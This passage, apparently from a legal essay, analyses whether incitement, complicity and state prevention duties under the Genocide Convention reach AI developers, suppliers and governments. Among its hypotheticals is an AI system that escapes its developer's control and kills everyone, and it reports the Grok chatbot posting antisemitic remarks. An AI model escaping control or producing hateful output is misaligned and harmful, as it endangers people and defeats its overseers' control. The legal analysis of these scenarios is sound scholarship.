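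A version of case B can come much closer to the offence. In this version, the advocate tells a hall full of engineers to finish a dangerous system and release it that night so that no human being is left alive. His call to kill is direct and public, and he intends the deaths. If a court accepted that someone who sets out to kill everyone intends to destroy each nation and religion as such, he would be guilty of incitement to genocide as soon as he had spoken, even if the engineers ignored him. On the more natural reading of "as such", he would not be guilty of that offence, though he might well have incited murder.

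A species is not a protected group under the Genocide Convention, but a prosecutor might still be tempted to cite a remark by Torres. If intelligent machines count as part of humanity, as they do on Bostrom's definition, then killing every *Homo sapiens* would leave some of humanity alive, and would be "more like genocide than omnicide". The victims would then at least be a group that not all of humanity belongs to.

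### Advertising and recruitment

AI companies' publicity might seem a better target than philosophy, because it gets people to act. A page recruiting engineers to help build superintelligence is a public call to action, and the engineers who respond may increase the danger.

The page asks them to write software. Incitement to genocide has to urge people to commit genocide, and urging them to join a dangerous project does not meet that requirement, even if the danger is enormous. A mountaineering club that advertises for members to climb a deadly peak is not asking them to die. Advertisements that tell customers to buy a product do not urge genocide either, nor does a chief executive who tells investors that the product will transform the world.

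Admitting the danger doesn't change this. If the executive in case A put her 10 per cent estimate on the recruitment page, applicants would learn that she was taking a terrible risk, but they would not read the estimate as an instruction to kill everyone. It would more likely put some of them off. She also lacks special intent, so she could not be guilty of incitement however reckless the advertisement was.

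The answer changes if the work itself is genocidal. A laboratory that openly recruited people to design a pathogen against an ethnic group would be inciting genocide, even if it used euphemisms such as "population research", provided the intended applicants understood them. If its director recruited only in private interviews, the incitement might not be public, though anyone who agreed to do the work could be part of a conspiracy.

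### Free speech

A definition of incitement broad enough to cover Sutton would probably also cover Benatar, and perhaps anyone who argues that the planet would be better off with fewer people. In the media case, the intervener warned that some governments could use a vague definition to silence their critics. The appeals judges were not convinced, but they required a direct appeal to commit genocide, which does much to prevent such misuse.

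American law protects more speech than the Convention does. A federal statute punishes direct and public incitement to genocide with up to five years in prison, but prosecutors must also satisfy the First Amendment. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker is trying to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. The Supreme Court used this test to reverse the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had spoken at a filmed rally about taking revenge on the government. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), it protected a demonstrator who had shouted about taking the street later, because his words were at most a call for illegal action "at some indefinite future time".

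A lecture about machines inheriting the Earth over the coming century is far from inciting an imminent crime. Even the Gaia Liberation Front's appeal might be protected speech, since it is addressed to whoever may one day have the skill to carry it out. The Convention does not require the crime to be imminent or likely, so the same words could in principle satisfy Article III(c) if they targeted a protected group. The United States prepared for such conflicts when it joined by attaching a reservation that the treaty does not require it to do anything its constitution prohibits.

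Canada's criminal code is worded more broadly and punishes anyone who "advocates or promotes genocide". But in Mugesera's case, the Supreme Court drew on the international decisions to interpret this wording and required direct incitement. The code also protected only the groups it listed.

### AI that incites people against an actual group

Article III(c) fits much better when AI helps to spread calls to destroy a real ethnic or religious group, which is the problem Anand discusses. Social media algorithms favour whatever keeps users engaged, whether or not it is true, and hateful content often keeps them engaged. Anand's examples include violent posts in Myanmar, and he argues that the media case can apply directly to platforms that automatically create and distribute such material on a large scale.

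In the simplest case, a propagandist asks a chatbot for ten thousand posts urging people to kill their Tutsi neighbours and publishes them through fake accounts. He is guilty of incitement even though he didn't write the words himself, because he used the chatbot as a tool. Investigators may struggle to find him if he hides his location with a virtual private network, but as Anand points out, that is a problem of proof and does not change the law.

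Managers of a platform whose algorithm promotes other people's posts are harder to hold liable. Anand turns to command responsibility, under which superiors answer for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. Its appeal is that superiors can be liable without sharing their subordinates' special intent. Nahimana remained guilty of incitement on this basis. The judges found that he could have stopped the RTLM broadcasts, partly because he had once intervened to stop the station's attacks on UN peacekeepers.

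But the RTLM journalists worked under Nahimana, while a platform's users do not work for its chief executive. An algorithm is not a subordinate either, since it cannot commit a crime for which a superior could answer. Anand recognises some of the limits. The ICC's appeals judges acquitted the Congolese commander Jean-Pierre Bemba in 2018 after considering how little he could do about troops in another country, and Anand thinks it may be similarly excessive to expect developers to foresee and control everything an autonomous system does. From the Yugoslav tribunal's case against Zejnil Delalić, Anand concludes that creating or licensing an AI product is not enough without demonstrable control. (Anand says that Delalić was convicted at trial and acquitted on appeal, but the trial judges had already acquitted him.)

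For more autonomous systems, Anand suggests borrowing from company law, where courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and hold owners personally liable for what their company did. International judges could similarly hold people liable if they carelessly built or failed to monitor a system that foreseeably broke international law. Anand admits this would be unprecedented. It would also punish carelessness under a provision that requires special intent, and it relies on analogy, which Article 22 of the Rome Statute forbids when judges define crimes.

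That leaves a gap when a chatbot produces incitement that no human intended. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X before the company deleted them and apologised. Praise of Hitler is hate speech, but without a call to act it would not be direct incitement even if a person had written it. If a chatbot did tell millions of users to exterminate a minority, every element of the offence could be present except intent. Prosecutors would need to find a person who had that intent, such as an engineer who had trained the system to say it, or a manager who discovered what it was saying and kept it running because he wanted the minority destroyed.

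Anand expects the ICC to struggle even with such a defendant, because of the cost of technical experts, uncooperative governments, and the lack of agreed standards for responsibility for AI. The article proposes more money for the court and amendments to the Rome Statute, but the engineer and the manager would be guilty under the existing text.

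## Complicity and the supply of AI systems

AI companies mostly make systems for others to use, so complicity is an obvious charge to try against them. An accomplice does not have to kill anyone. On most readings of Article III(e), she does not have to want the group destroyed either, so a complicity charge would avoid the main obstacle to premise 3.

Complicity requires someone else to commit the genocide. Conspiracy and incitement are complete crimes before anyone is killed, but a person who supplies poison to a death squad is not guilty of complicity in genocide if the squad never tries to use it. Prosecutors therefore couldn't use a complicity charge to stop a training run.

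### A principal and a contribution

The appeals judges in the case of Radislav Krstić, a Bosnian Serb general, said that a court may convict someone of aiding genocide even if nobody has tried or identified the principal perpetrators. The court must still be satisfied that somebody committed the crime with special intent.

The help must also have a substantial effect on the crime. Coco explains that the tribunals have counted help given far from the crime and long before it, even when the helper and the killers had no agreement. On this reasoning, the developer of a weapon system with the potential for unlawful use could be responsible for what an army later does with it. The help need not be indispensable. A model that turns phone records into a list of home addresses could contribute substantially to a massacre, even if clerks could have drawn up the same list more slowly. Drafting the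 army's press releases probably would not have a substantial effect.

Encouraging a crime can count as complicity, as can supplying equipment for it. Instigation, which means prompting someone to commit a crime, does not have to be public, so it could cover a chatbot's private conversation with one user if an engineer had designed the chatbot to provoke violence. Unlike incitement, it is punishable only if someone goes on to commit or attempt the crime. The prompting must also have influenced that person, so, as Coco notes, someone who has already decided to commit the crime cannot be instigated.

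### Awareness or purpose

Courts disagree about what an accomplice to genocide must know or intend. In Bosnia's case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice left open in 2007 whether an accomplice must share the special intent, but held that an accomplice must at least be aware that the principal has it. Serbia had given the Bosnian Serb army money, weapons and political support, and kept helping it during the Srebrenica massacre. Bosnia lost on complicity because the judges were not convinced that anyone had told the authorities in Belgrade about the decision to kill the men of Srebrenica, which the Bosnian Serbs made shortly before carrying it out.

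The Convention's drafters briefly discussed in 1948 whether complicity had to be deliberate. Britain proposed that the text say "deliberate" complicity, but withdrew the proposal after other delegates said the word was unnecessary because complicity in genocide had to be deliberate anyway.

The Yugoslav and Rwanda tribunals required an aider and abettor to know of the perpetrators' genocidal aim, so Krstić was guilty as an accomplice even though he did not share his superiors' aim. A supplier who knows that his customers intend genocide but cares only about the money is in much the same position. Krstić's judges did suggest, however, that forms of complicity broader than aiding and abetting might require the accomplice to share the aim.

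The law briefly looked much better for suppliers. Momčilo Perišić, the head of the Yugoslav army, had sent weapons and officers to the Bosnian Serbs. In 2013 the Yugoslav tribunal's appeals judges acquitted him because his help went to the war effort in general and was not "specifically directed" at crimes. Within a year, another appeals panel at the same tribunal and the Special Court for Sierra Leone had both rejected this requirement. The Special Court upheld the conviction of Liberia's former president, Charles Taylor, for helping rebels who committed atrocities. If the requirement had become settled law, a company that sold a general-purpose model to an army could have answered almost any charge by pointing to the lawful things the army did with it.

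Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute requires more than knowledge: the accomplice must act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. Coco notes that the accomplice does not have to share the killers' special intent, as long as she knows about it, but she must intend her help to facilitate the crime. An arms dealer who does not care whether his customers use the guns can argue that his purpose was profit. A prosecutor could reply that someone who knows exactly what his help is for, and keeps giving it, has made facilitating the crime his purpose.

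Coco illustrates the gap with an intelligence officer who oversees a system that flags people by ethnicity and religion. The officer knows the government could misuse it but thinks national security justifies it, and the government then uses the data to round people up. A court that requires only knowledge might convict the officer of aiding persecution, but the ICC might not.

ICC prosecutors could also use Article 25(3)(d), which covers contributions to crimes by groups with a common purpose. It applies to a person who contributes intentionally and knows that the group intends to commit the crime, even if she doesn't care whether the group succeeds. Coco thinks it could apply to a technology supplier who maintains an AI system for a client despite knowing of the client's criminal plans. However, Rethinking SLIC's *The Easy Way Out*, a blog post on international criminal law, notes that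 the person must contribute to the crimes, not merely to the group. It adds that ICC judges disagree about whether the contribution must be significant. The post counts only two ICC convictions under this provision, including that of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader who had helped to obtain weapons for an attack on a village.

### If the system acts on its own

None of these standards covers the executive in case A, who releases a system that escapes her control and kills everyone. Complicity requires a principal, and the only candidate is the system.

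No court has recognised a machine as the principal in a crime. *Securing justice for cyber-enabled international crimes* (Wilmshurst, Moynihan and van Benthem, 2026), a paper for the think tank Chatham House, explains that only natural persons can commit crimes under the Rome Statute. This rules out companies and "inanimate artefacts, such as AI applications".

Some scholars use the term "hard AI crime" for harm that nobody can trace to a person's wrongful act. Coco's objection to using joint criminal enterprise in such cases also applies to complicity, because there is no crime that anyone could have aided.

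Genocide is defined by the principal's aim, and an accomplice is guilty partly because she knows of that aim. These requirements are therefore more than technicalities that judges would abandon if the stakes were high enough. Even if a court treated the system as a person and its goals as intentions, a system like the one Stuart Russell described would not be aiming at any protected group as such. The executive, on her own estimate of the risk, also would not have known that the system was going to kill anyone.

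### Attempts to supply the missing principal

The simplest proposal is to treat the AI system as a tool. Coco gives the example of a cyberwarfare specialist who corrupts the data behind an enemy's targeting system so that it misidentifies hospitals as military targets. The enemy's own forces then unknowingly bomb the hospitals. The specialist is a principal, as if he had bombed them himself. This approach works well for people who intend harm.

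Treating the AI system as the executive's tool does not help the prosecutor, because it makes her the principal, and a principal in genocide needs special intent. Complicity was attractive because it seemed to require only that she know of someone else's genocidal aim. If the system is a tool, there is no one else, so the prosecutor must prove her own special intent (premise 3).

A person can also be a perpetrator by committing a crime through someone else, which is called indirect perpetration. A doctor who hands a nurse a syringe of poison, telling her it is medicine, commits murder through her. Article 25(3)(a) of the Rome Statute covers crimes committed "through another person, regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible", and several scholars think an AI system could take the nurse's place. Coco objects that an AI system is not a person used like an instrument,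 as the nurse is, but an actual instrument. He adds that the objection has little practical effect, since the human is a perpetrator on either view.

On either view, the executive would also need a perpetrator's state of mind. The doctor who uses a nurse to kill his patient wants the patient dead. An executive who has lost control of her system fits that description poorly.

*Constructing “Electronic Liability” for International Crimes* (Swart, 2023) proposes holding the machine itself liable. Swart argues that the people behind an autonomous system are often hard to identify, and that some weapons can already choose and attack targets without human input. She would give machines legal personality, as the law already does for companies, and make them liable without proof of fault (strict liability).

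Her examples of genocide do not depend on this. One is China's surveillance of the Uighurs, which she treats as part of a genocide, though China denies committing genocide. The other is the Myanmar military's use of Facebook against the Rohingya. In both, human officials chose whom to target, so a court could treat the technology as their tool.

Strict liability creates a further problem in case A. If a court can find a machine liable without asking what it intended, there may be no special intent for the executive to know about. She would then have assisted an offence other than the one in Article II, even if legislators called it genocide. Punishing the machine would achieve little. Coco points out that it cannot suffer or feel guilt, and that it is unclear what its punishment would involve.

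Strict liability for human beings would at least cover the developer. Coco discusses a proposal by Christine Carpenter to apply it to AI-enabled attacks that are "ultrahazardous", judged by the size of the risk, whether reasonable care could eliminate it, and how uncommon the activity is. A training run is not an attack, though one with a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone would seem to be ultrahazardous. International criminal law also does not generally punish even negligence, let alone conduct without fault, and Article 22 of the Rome Statute would stop ICC judges from introducing strict liability themselves.

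### The men who sold Zyklon B

Complicity fits case C much better, because the killers are people with special intent. Before the Convention existed, courts were already dealing with companies that supplied mass killers.

In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried Bruno Tesch, his deputy Karl Weinbacher and the technician Joachim Drosihn. Tesch's firm distributed Zyklon B, a cyanide-based pesticide that the SS had used to murder people at Auschwitz and other camps. The charge was a war crime, but the central question, whether the accused knew what the customer was doing with the product, would also arise in a case against an AI supplier.

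Zyklon B had a lawful use in killing lice and other vermin. The firm sold it for that purpose, and the defence said the accused had believed the camps wanted it for that too. The judge advocate, a lawyer who advised the court, said its members had to be sure that the gas had killed Allied nationals, that Tesch's firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew its purpose. A former employee testified that he had read a travel report in which Tesch recorded a discussion with army officers about using the gas to kill Jews.

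There was less direct evidence about Weinbacher, but he ran the firm during Tesch's long absences, and the judge advocate told the court it could take his position into account. The court convicted both men, and the British hanged them. The court acquitted Drosihn. The judge advocate had said that if Drosihn could not have influenced or prevented the deliveries, he was not guilty, whatever he knew about their use.

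This is a weak precedent, because the court gave no reasons and lawyers have to rely on the judge advocate's summing-up. American judges at Nuremberg were more reluctant to infer knowledge. In 1948 they acquitted directors of the chemical company IG Farben who sat on the supervisory board of another company that sold Zyklon B. The judges found that large shipments to concentration camps did not by themselves prove that the directors knew about the murders.

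AI executives could rely on this ruling if the only evidence against them was that an army used their model heavily. Drosihn's acquittal may be more useful to their engineers, since an engineer who notices what a customer is doing but has no say over the contract is in a similar position to his. But if she personally adapts the model for the killers, she makes her own contribution.

### The man who sold chemicals to Iraq

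In the 1980s a Dutch trader, Frans van Anraat, sold Saddam Hussein's government more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol, a chemical used in the textile industry and as an ingredient of mustard gas. Iraq used mustard gas in its war with Iran and against its own Kurdish population. Dutch prosecutors charged van Anraat with complicity in genocide and in war crimes.

In 2005 the trial judges in The Hague found that Iraq had committed genocide against the Kurds, which established the underlying crime needed for complicity. They still acquitted van Anraat of complicity in genocide, because the evidence did not show that he knew of the regime's genocidal aim when he made the deliveries. On this charge they followed the international tribunals and required actual knowledge, although Dutch law often allows courts to convict an accomplice who consciously accepted a considerable chance of the crime.

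They convicted him of complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to 15 years. His knowledge of the chemical and its likely use mattered to this conviction, and he had kept supplying a country known to be using poison gas. The appeals court upheld the acquittal on genocide and raised the sentence to 17 years, which the Dutch Supreme Court later cut by six months because the proceedings had taken so long.

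His case shows that a supplier can know his customers are using his product to commit atrocities and still not be an accomplice to genocide. He may know that an army gasses villages without knowing that it wants to destroy the people who live in them. Prosecutors may therefore find it much easier to convict an AI supplier of complicity in war crimes than of complicity in genocide.

### What an AI company would have to know, and when

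A hypothetical company runs a language model on its own servers and sells access to an army. In January the army says it wants help with translation and logistics. In March newspapers report that soldiers have burned villages belonging to an ethnic minority. In May the army asks the company's engineers to adapt the model to guess people's ethnicity from their names and addresses. In June a support engineer sees a request for a list of every family from that minority in one town, along with an order to kill every member of the minority in the country, including children. She tells the chief executive, who renews the contract in July.

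In January, nobody at the company is an accomplice. Knowing that armies sometimes commit genocide is not enough, or every manufacturer of army trucks would be guilty. For the same reason, a developer is not an accomplice when a stranger misuses her model to design a pathogen against an ethnic group. Even if she has published a long report on the risk of exactly this kind of misuse, she does not know about the stranger or his aim.

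The March reports point to serious crimes. But an army that only wants to drive people out also burns villages, so a court applying van Anraat's case would probably still acquit on genocide. The May request is more damaging because it connects the product to the victims' ethnicity. If the engineers agree to it, they might be complicit in persecution, though perhaps still not in genocide.

Once the chief executive has read the June order, she knows what the army intends, and each list the model produces after that is further help to it. At the ICC, she could claim that she only wanted the revenue. This might defeat a charge under Article 25(3)(c), so a prosecutor would probably charge her under Article 25(3)(d) instead, which does not require her to want the crime to succeed.

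Van Anraat could not recall his chemicals after he delivered them, but a company that hosts a model can cut off a customer and may have records of what the customer asked for. What the company learns during a contract therefore matters more than it did in his case. A company that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work, which anyone can then download and run) is closer to van Anraat's position. It cannot take the model back, so a court would look mainly at what its staff knew when they released it and at any help they gave afterwards.

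The person on trial must personally have the relevant knowledge. Coco describes a "problem of many hands", because programmers, companies, soldiers and politicians all contribute to an AI system and its use. At a large company, the engineer who sees the logs may not be able to end the contract, and a criminal court cannot convict the chief executive by attributing the engineer's knowledge to her. It would be different if she had told her staff to keep such things from her, because many courts treat deliberately avoiding the truth as equivalent to knowing it.

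An American court would probably require more than knowledge. The Just Security guide to criminal liability for AI compares FedEx, whose prosecution collapsed, with Backpage, a website that carried advertisements for prostitution. Backpage's staff edited the advertisements to hide what they were selling and coached customers on getting past the site's moderators. Several executives pleaded guilty or were convicted at trial. The guide suggests considering how detailed the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and how far the company shaped its business around them. A standard chatbot subscription resembles FedEx's deliveries, while building an ethnicity detector for an army that is killing an ethnic minority is much closer to what Backpage did.

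### The ICC prosecutor's cyber policy

On 3 December 2025 the ICC's Office of the Prosecutor issued a policy on crimes that people commit or facilitate by cyber means. The American Society of International Law calls it the first major policy response by an international prosecuting authority to the effect of new technologies on its work.

GMA News' *ICC prosecutor launches policy on probing cyber crimes* reports that the prosecutor's office says it is prepared to prosecute "both the perpetrators and the facilitators". The principal's crime need not involve computers, so the policy could cover a model that helps gunmen find families.

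In passages of the final text reproduced on its page *International Criminal Court explains how it will investigate and prosecute serious international crimes* (2025), the ICC Office of the Prosecutor says it will investigate individuals equally whether or not they were acting commercially. It may also contact a company or its staff directly if it has reason to believe they are involved in a crime. The stated purposes include "putting them on notice" and encouraging them to stop the activity or cut ties with the people responsible.

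Such a notice could decide a later trial, because an executive who had received one would struggle to deny knowing what her customer was doing. For a charge of complicity in genocide, however, the notice would need to describe the customer's aim to destroy a group. If it warned only that the customer was killing civilians, she could still use van Anraat's defence that she did not know of the genocidal intent.

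The office's earlier *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute*, published for consultation in March 2025, suggested that Article 25(3)(d) might be especially effective against people who facilitate such crimes. Rethinking SLIC criticised the draft for not explaining why, and suggested that the attraction was a lower standard of proof. The post also cites the legal scholar Tomas Hamilton, who thinks that people who operate electronically from far away can more credibly claim not to know about specific crimes. His argument is plausible for the developer of a chatbot with millions of users, but less so for the developer of a custom system with a support team.

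In its *Position Paper*, a working group of the ICC Bar Association (ICCBA) asked the prosecutor's office to explain how judges should infer intent when a system is opaque or partly autonomous. In particular, it asked what "the ordinary course of events" means for AI tools whose outputs are not fully predictable. ASIL reports that the office's final policy recognises the need to understand how autonomous systems affect responsibility. But the policy does not bind the judges, and it cannot extend criminal liability under the Rome Statute to machines.

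Just Security's *Securing Justice for Cyber-Enabled International Crimes* similarly advises companies that provide AI tools to armed forces to include complicity in their risk assessments. It refers to people who "purposefully" facilitate a crime, which reflects the stricter ICC standard.

### Current allegations about military AI

The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court to Take into Account* (2026) summarises a brief that outside groups filed in Anthropic's lawsuit against the US Department of War. The brief is one of the more direct accusations against an AI company. The groups allege that the department has used Anthropic's model Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran, where they say estimates put civilian deaths at over 1,200. In their view, AI recommends targets so quickly that the humans who approve the strikes do little more than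 rubber-stamp them.

Anthropic does not appear to have answered the brief publicly. It argues in the lawsuit that the government is punishing it for refusing to allow its models to be used for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The groups reply that these limits would still permit the conduct they object to. They raise war crimes and possible crimes against humanity, but not complicity in genocide. One of the lawyers involved did refer to a "genocidal campaign" in Gaza and said that big technology companies had enabled the disregard for human life there.

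Accusations about Gaza fit Article III(e) more closely. In 2025 Francesca Albanese, a United Nations special rapporteur, accused companies including Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon of supporting what she called an economy of genocide. A UN commission of inquiry concluded that September that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza. Israel rejects that finding. The commission is not a court, so anyone prosecuting a supplier would first have to prove that genocide occurred, and then what particular people at the company knew.

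Microsoft said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its cloud and AI services to target or harm people in Gaza, but that it could not see how customers used its software on their own machines. In August the *Guardian* and two partner publications reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Their sources said the recordings had helped in choosing targets for air strikes. Microsoft opened a second review, and in September it said it had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting. It said it had disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry because its terms did not allow mass surveillance of civilians.

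## The duty of states to prevent genocide

Premise 5 is that states must act once they know of the risk. It concerns the government in case D, which has heard the warnings about dangerous AI and does nothing. If the Convention obliges any government to regulate AI companies, the obligation comes from Article I, in which the parties undertake to prevent genocide.

For almost sixty years, it was unclear how much the duty to prevent genocide required of states. *Bystanders No More* (Mashkovich, 2026), a law review article on the duties of states outside a conflict, notes that the drafters did not specify what a state must do about a genocide that threatens people in another country. The International Court of Justice answered most of this question in 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia.

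### What Serbia failed to do

The International Court of Justice found that Serbia had violated its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, although Bosnia had not proved that Serbia committed the genocide or was complicit in it. The court treated prevention as a separate obligation, which a state can break by doing nothing.

The obligation is one of conduct rather than result, so a state must use "all means reasonably available" to prevent genocide but does not have to succeed. It breaks the Convention if it manifestly fails to take steps that were within its power and might have helped. How much it must do depends on its capacity to influence the people likely to commit genocide. The judges mentioned the state's distance from the events, its political and other links with those people, and the limits international law places on its actions. Serbia had closer military, political and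 financial links with the Bosnian Serbs than any other party to the Convention, so the judges expected more of it than of other states.

The duty begins when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. On 14 July 1995, while the killing was under way, the European Union's negotiator Carl Bildt met Serbia's president, Slobodan Milošević, and pressed him to get the Red Cross and the UN refugee agency access to the people of Srebrenica. Milošević also knew how deeply the Bosnian Serbs and the Muslims of the region hated each other. The judges concluded that the serious risk must have been clear to him, even though he may not have known of the plan to carry out the killings. Serbia claimed it had been powerless, but it could not point to any attempt it had made to prevent them.

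The court confirmed this approach in November 2026, when it ruled against Myanmar. According to Akin, the judges held that a state may not stay passive and wait for a genocide to be complete. They found that Myanmar had broken the duty by failing to stop civilians who acted alongside its soldiers. A defender of premise 5 can cite this finding because those civilians, like AI executives, were private individuals on the state's own territory. Failure to prevent genocide is also somewhat easier to prove than genocide itself. Aceris Law reports that the judges required "fully conclusive" evidence for genocide, but only a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the claim for failure to prevent it.

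### The argument against governments that host AI laboratories

Serbia had to influence an army in another country. The American government can pass a law that binds every AI company in California, inspect their data centres and restrict the sale of chips. China's government has at least as much power over its own laboratories. International law does little to limit how a state regulates companies on its own territory, so both governments have more capacity to influence, the court's main criterion, than Serbia did.

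The Dutch government also has some influence, because it controls exports by ASML, the company whose machines the makers of the most advanced chips depend on. Mashkovich emphasises that the duty to prevent genocide extends beyond a state's borders, so on this argument the Netherlands would have to use that control.

The warnings about AI are also more explicit than the one Milošević received. Bildt asked for access for aid workers, and the judges expected Milošević to understand what might happen without it. Sam Altman told the Security Council outright that people could lose control to AI. The court has never said what probability counts as a "serious risk", but if someone had warned Belgrade in early July 1995 of a one in ten chance that the Bosnian Serb army would exterminate the men of Srebrenica, it is hard to imagine the judges calling that risk trivial.

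The defender's best point is a reply to governments' most common excuse for inaction, that foreign companies would overtake their own. In 2007 the International Court of Justice considered it irrelevant whether a state could prove that its efforts would have failed, partly because several states, each doing its part, might together have prevented what none could prevent alone. Neither the United States nor China could therefore defend its inaction by citing competition from the other.

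The government itself does not need special intent to breach the duty. Serbia breached it even though no one proved that its leaders wanted to destroy the Muslims of Srebrenica. Premise 5 therefore seems not to require premise 3, whereas all the criminal charges against the executive in case A do.

### The risk has to be a risk of genocide

A state can breach the duty to prevent genocide without having special intent itself, but the danger it knows about must involve someone who has that intent or may form it. The International Court of Justice described the duty as using means likely to deter people "suspected of preparing genocide", or people whom the state reasonably suspects of harbouring special intent. The engineers at an AI company would be hard to fit into either group, because they are trying to build a product and mostly dread the outcome the state would be trying to prevent.

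Suppose engineers warn a government that a badly built dam is about to collapse above a valley where an ethnic minority lives. The government ignores them, the dam breaks and the minority is wiped out. This may well be a crime, and the government has surely failed in its duty under human rights law to protect life, but it has not failed to prevent a genocide. Article I would have required the government to act if it had known that the dam's owner was leaving the cracks unrepaired because he wanted those people dead, even though the harm would have been the same.

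Case D resembles the first version of the dam, because the governments at the Security Council heard about a possible catastrophe that nobody intends. Even a 90 per cent chance of such an accident would not be a risk of genocide, which requires intent.

In its 2007 judgment, the International Court of Justice was careful not to generalise about duties to prevent. It listed other treaties that oblige states to prevent particular wrongs, such as torture, terrorist bombings and attacks on diplomats, and said that each duty depends on the wording of its treaty and on what the treaty is meant to prevent. It also declined to decide whether states have any general duty to stop others from violating basic norms. This weakens the argument that, because the Genocide Convention exists to protect peoples from destruction, the duty in Article I should cover every way in which they might be destroyed.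 That reading would also oblige states to prevent epidemics and volcanic eruptions, and it is very unlikely that the states of 1948 thought they were promising to do so.

The intent might conceivably be the AI system's own, if a superintelligence set out to destroy one particular nation. The Convention's text is a slightly smaller obstacle to this argument in a case against a state than in a criminal trial, because no court would have to convict the machine. But Article IV refers only to persons as perpetrators, and the warnings are about systems that would kill everyone, not one that singles out a nation.

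### Where the duty could require action on AI

Article I fits case C much better. In the earlier example of a company that sells an army access to its language model, the chief executive probably does not become an accomplice to genocide until she reads the order to kill in June. Her government may have to act sooner, because it needs to be aware only of a serious risk. The villages burned by March and the army's request in May for a tool that guesses people's ethnicity might be enough. If the government can suspend the company's export licence, it should do so in May.

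In 2024 Nicaragua brought a claim of this kind against Germany, alleging among other things that Germany was failing to prevent genocide in Gaza while exporting arms to Israel. The judges declined to order emergency measures, noting that the value of German export licences had fallen from about €200 million in October 2023 to about €1 million the following March. They did not decide whether the earlier exports were lawful, but a government that licenses AI exports could reasonably infer that cutting off supplies counts in its favour.

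Article I would also apply if the police learned that a group was using a chatbot to design a pathogen against an ethnic minority. A government's duty is less clear when it knows only that someone might eventually try. The judges tied the duty to the state's influence over persons likely to commit genocide. Without some such limit, every government would have to ban machetes, which were a common weapon in the Rwandan genocide. But if a model gave each of its hundreds of millions of users the ability to exterminate a people, a few of them would probably want to. A court might then find a serious risk of genocide without identifying a suspect.

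This is probably the Convention's best argument for AI regulation. It would support safeguards against designing pathogens, and perhaps checks on who gets access to the most capable models, but not a ban on superintelligence as such.

A state can also be an accomplice, but only if it does more than fail to act. In 2007 the judges equated state complicity in genocide with the general rule on one state's "aid or assistance" to another's wrongful act. The state must have helped, and its officials must have known that the killers had special intent. The government in case D has not helped anyone. A government that funds a laboratory or lends it computing power is not helping anyone to commit genocide unless someone there intends it. If the government ran the laboratory, or had effective control over the work in question, the laboratory's conduct would count as the government's own, and the court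 would have to decide whether the government itself had special intent. A court could hold a government responsible for complicity if it supplied a targeting system to an army it knew was exterminating a minority.

### No breach until something happens

Even if a court disagreed and held that a serious risk of unintended extinction triggers the duty, the government in case D would not have broken the Convention. The judges held in 2007 that a state can be responsible for failing to prevent genocide only if genocide occurs. They based this on a general rule of state responsibility, under which a state breaches an obligation to prevent an event when the event happens.

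The duty itself starts before any killing, since, as the judges pointed out, a duty to prevent would otherwise be absurd. A government can therefore ignore the duty for years without being held responsible, as long as no genocide occurs. On the executive's estimate, there is a 90 per cent chance that everyone survives, in which case the government has broken no obligation, and a 10 per cent chance of a breach that no judges would be left to rule on.

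The wording may allow for an earlier breach. In the same paragraph, the judges wrote that the breach occurs when genocide "or any of the other acts listed in Article III" begins. Those acts include conspiracy, incitement and attempt, which can all happen before anyone is killed. A government that ignored good intelligence about a plot to release an ethnically targeted pathogen might therefore be in breach as soon as the plotters reached their agreement. This reading is open to dispute, because the paragraph opens by requiring genocide itself. It also doesn't cover case D, where nobody has committed genocide or any of the other listed acts.

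Article V might avoid this problem. It requires states to pass the legislation necessary to give effect to the Convention, and nothing in it makes that obligation depend on a genocide having happened. According to Akin, Myanmar also broke this obligation. A campaigner could present an AI safety law as the missing legislation, but Article V is mainly about penalties for genocide, and such a law would be necessary to give effect to the Convention only if the Convention already required governments to prevent AI accidents.

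A ruling after the event might also do little for any survivors. Bosnia received no compensation for Serbia's failure to prevent the massacre. The judges found no "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the failure and the harm, and treated their declaration that Serbia had broken the treaty as appropriate satisfaction (Verfassungsblog, 2026).

### Orders before judgment

The court can act before a catastrophe by ordering provisional measures, which are binding instructions to protect the parties' rights until it decides the case. The Gambia sued Myanmar on 11 November 2019 and had its order by 23 January 2020, almost seven years before the final judgment. The 17 judges were unanimous and told Myanmar to report within four months, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Court Orders Myanmar to Protect Rohingya from Genocide*. IIMM's *ICJ*, a page by the United Nations body that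 collects evidence about crimes in Myanmar, quotes the main instruction to "take all measures within its power" to prevent genocidal acts.

A state seeking such an order has to show a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm to the rights it claims. Human extinction is clearly irreparable. It may also be imminent in the court's sense, because the judges ask whether the harm could occur at any moment before their final decision. If a 10 per cent risk were spread evenly over the decade that Evan Hubinger's estimate covers, about 7 per cent would fall within the seven years that the Myanmar case took.

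The applicant must also show that the rights it asserts are "plausible". In January 2024, in South Africa's case over Gaza, the judges found that at least some of the rights South Africa claimed were plausible and ordered Israel to take all measures within its power to prevent genocidal acts. Joan Donoghue, the court's president when it made the order, told the BBC that April that the judges had decided that Palestinians had a plausible right to be protected from genocide and that South Africa could bring the claim. She said they had not found it plausible that Israel was committing genocide, as many news reports had claimed. The court has still not ruled on whether Israel broke the Convention, which Israel denies, and Mail & Guardian reports that Israel's last written pleading is not due until May 2029.

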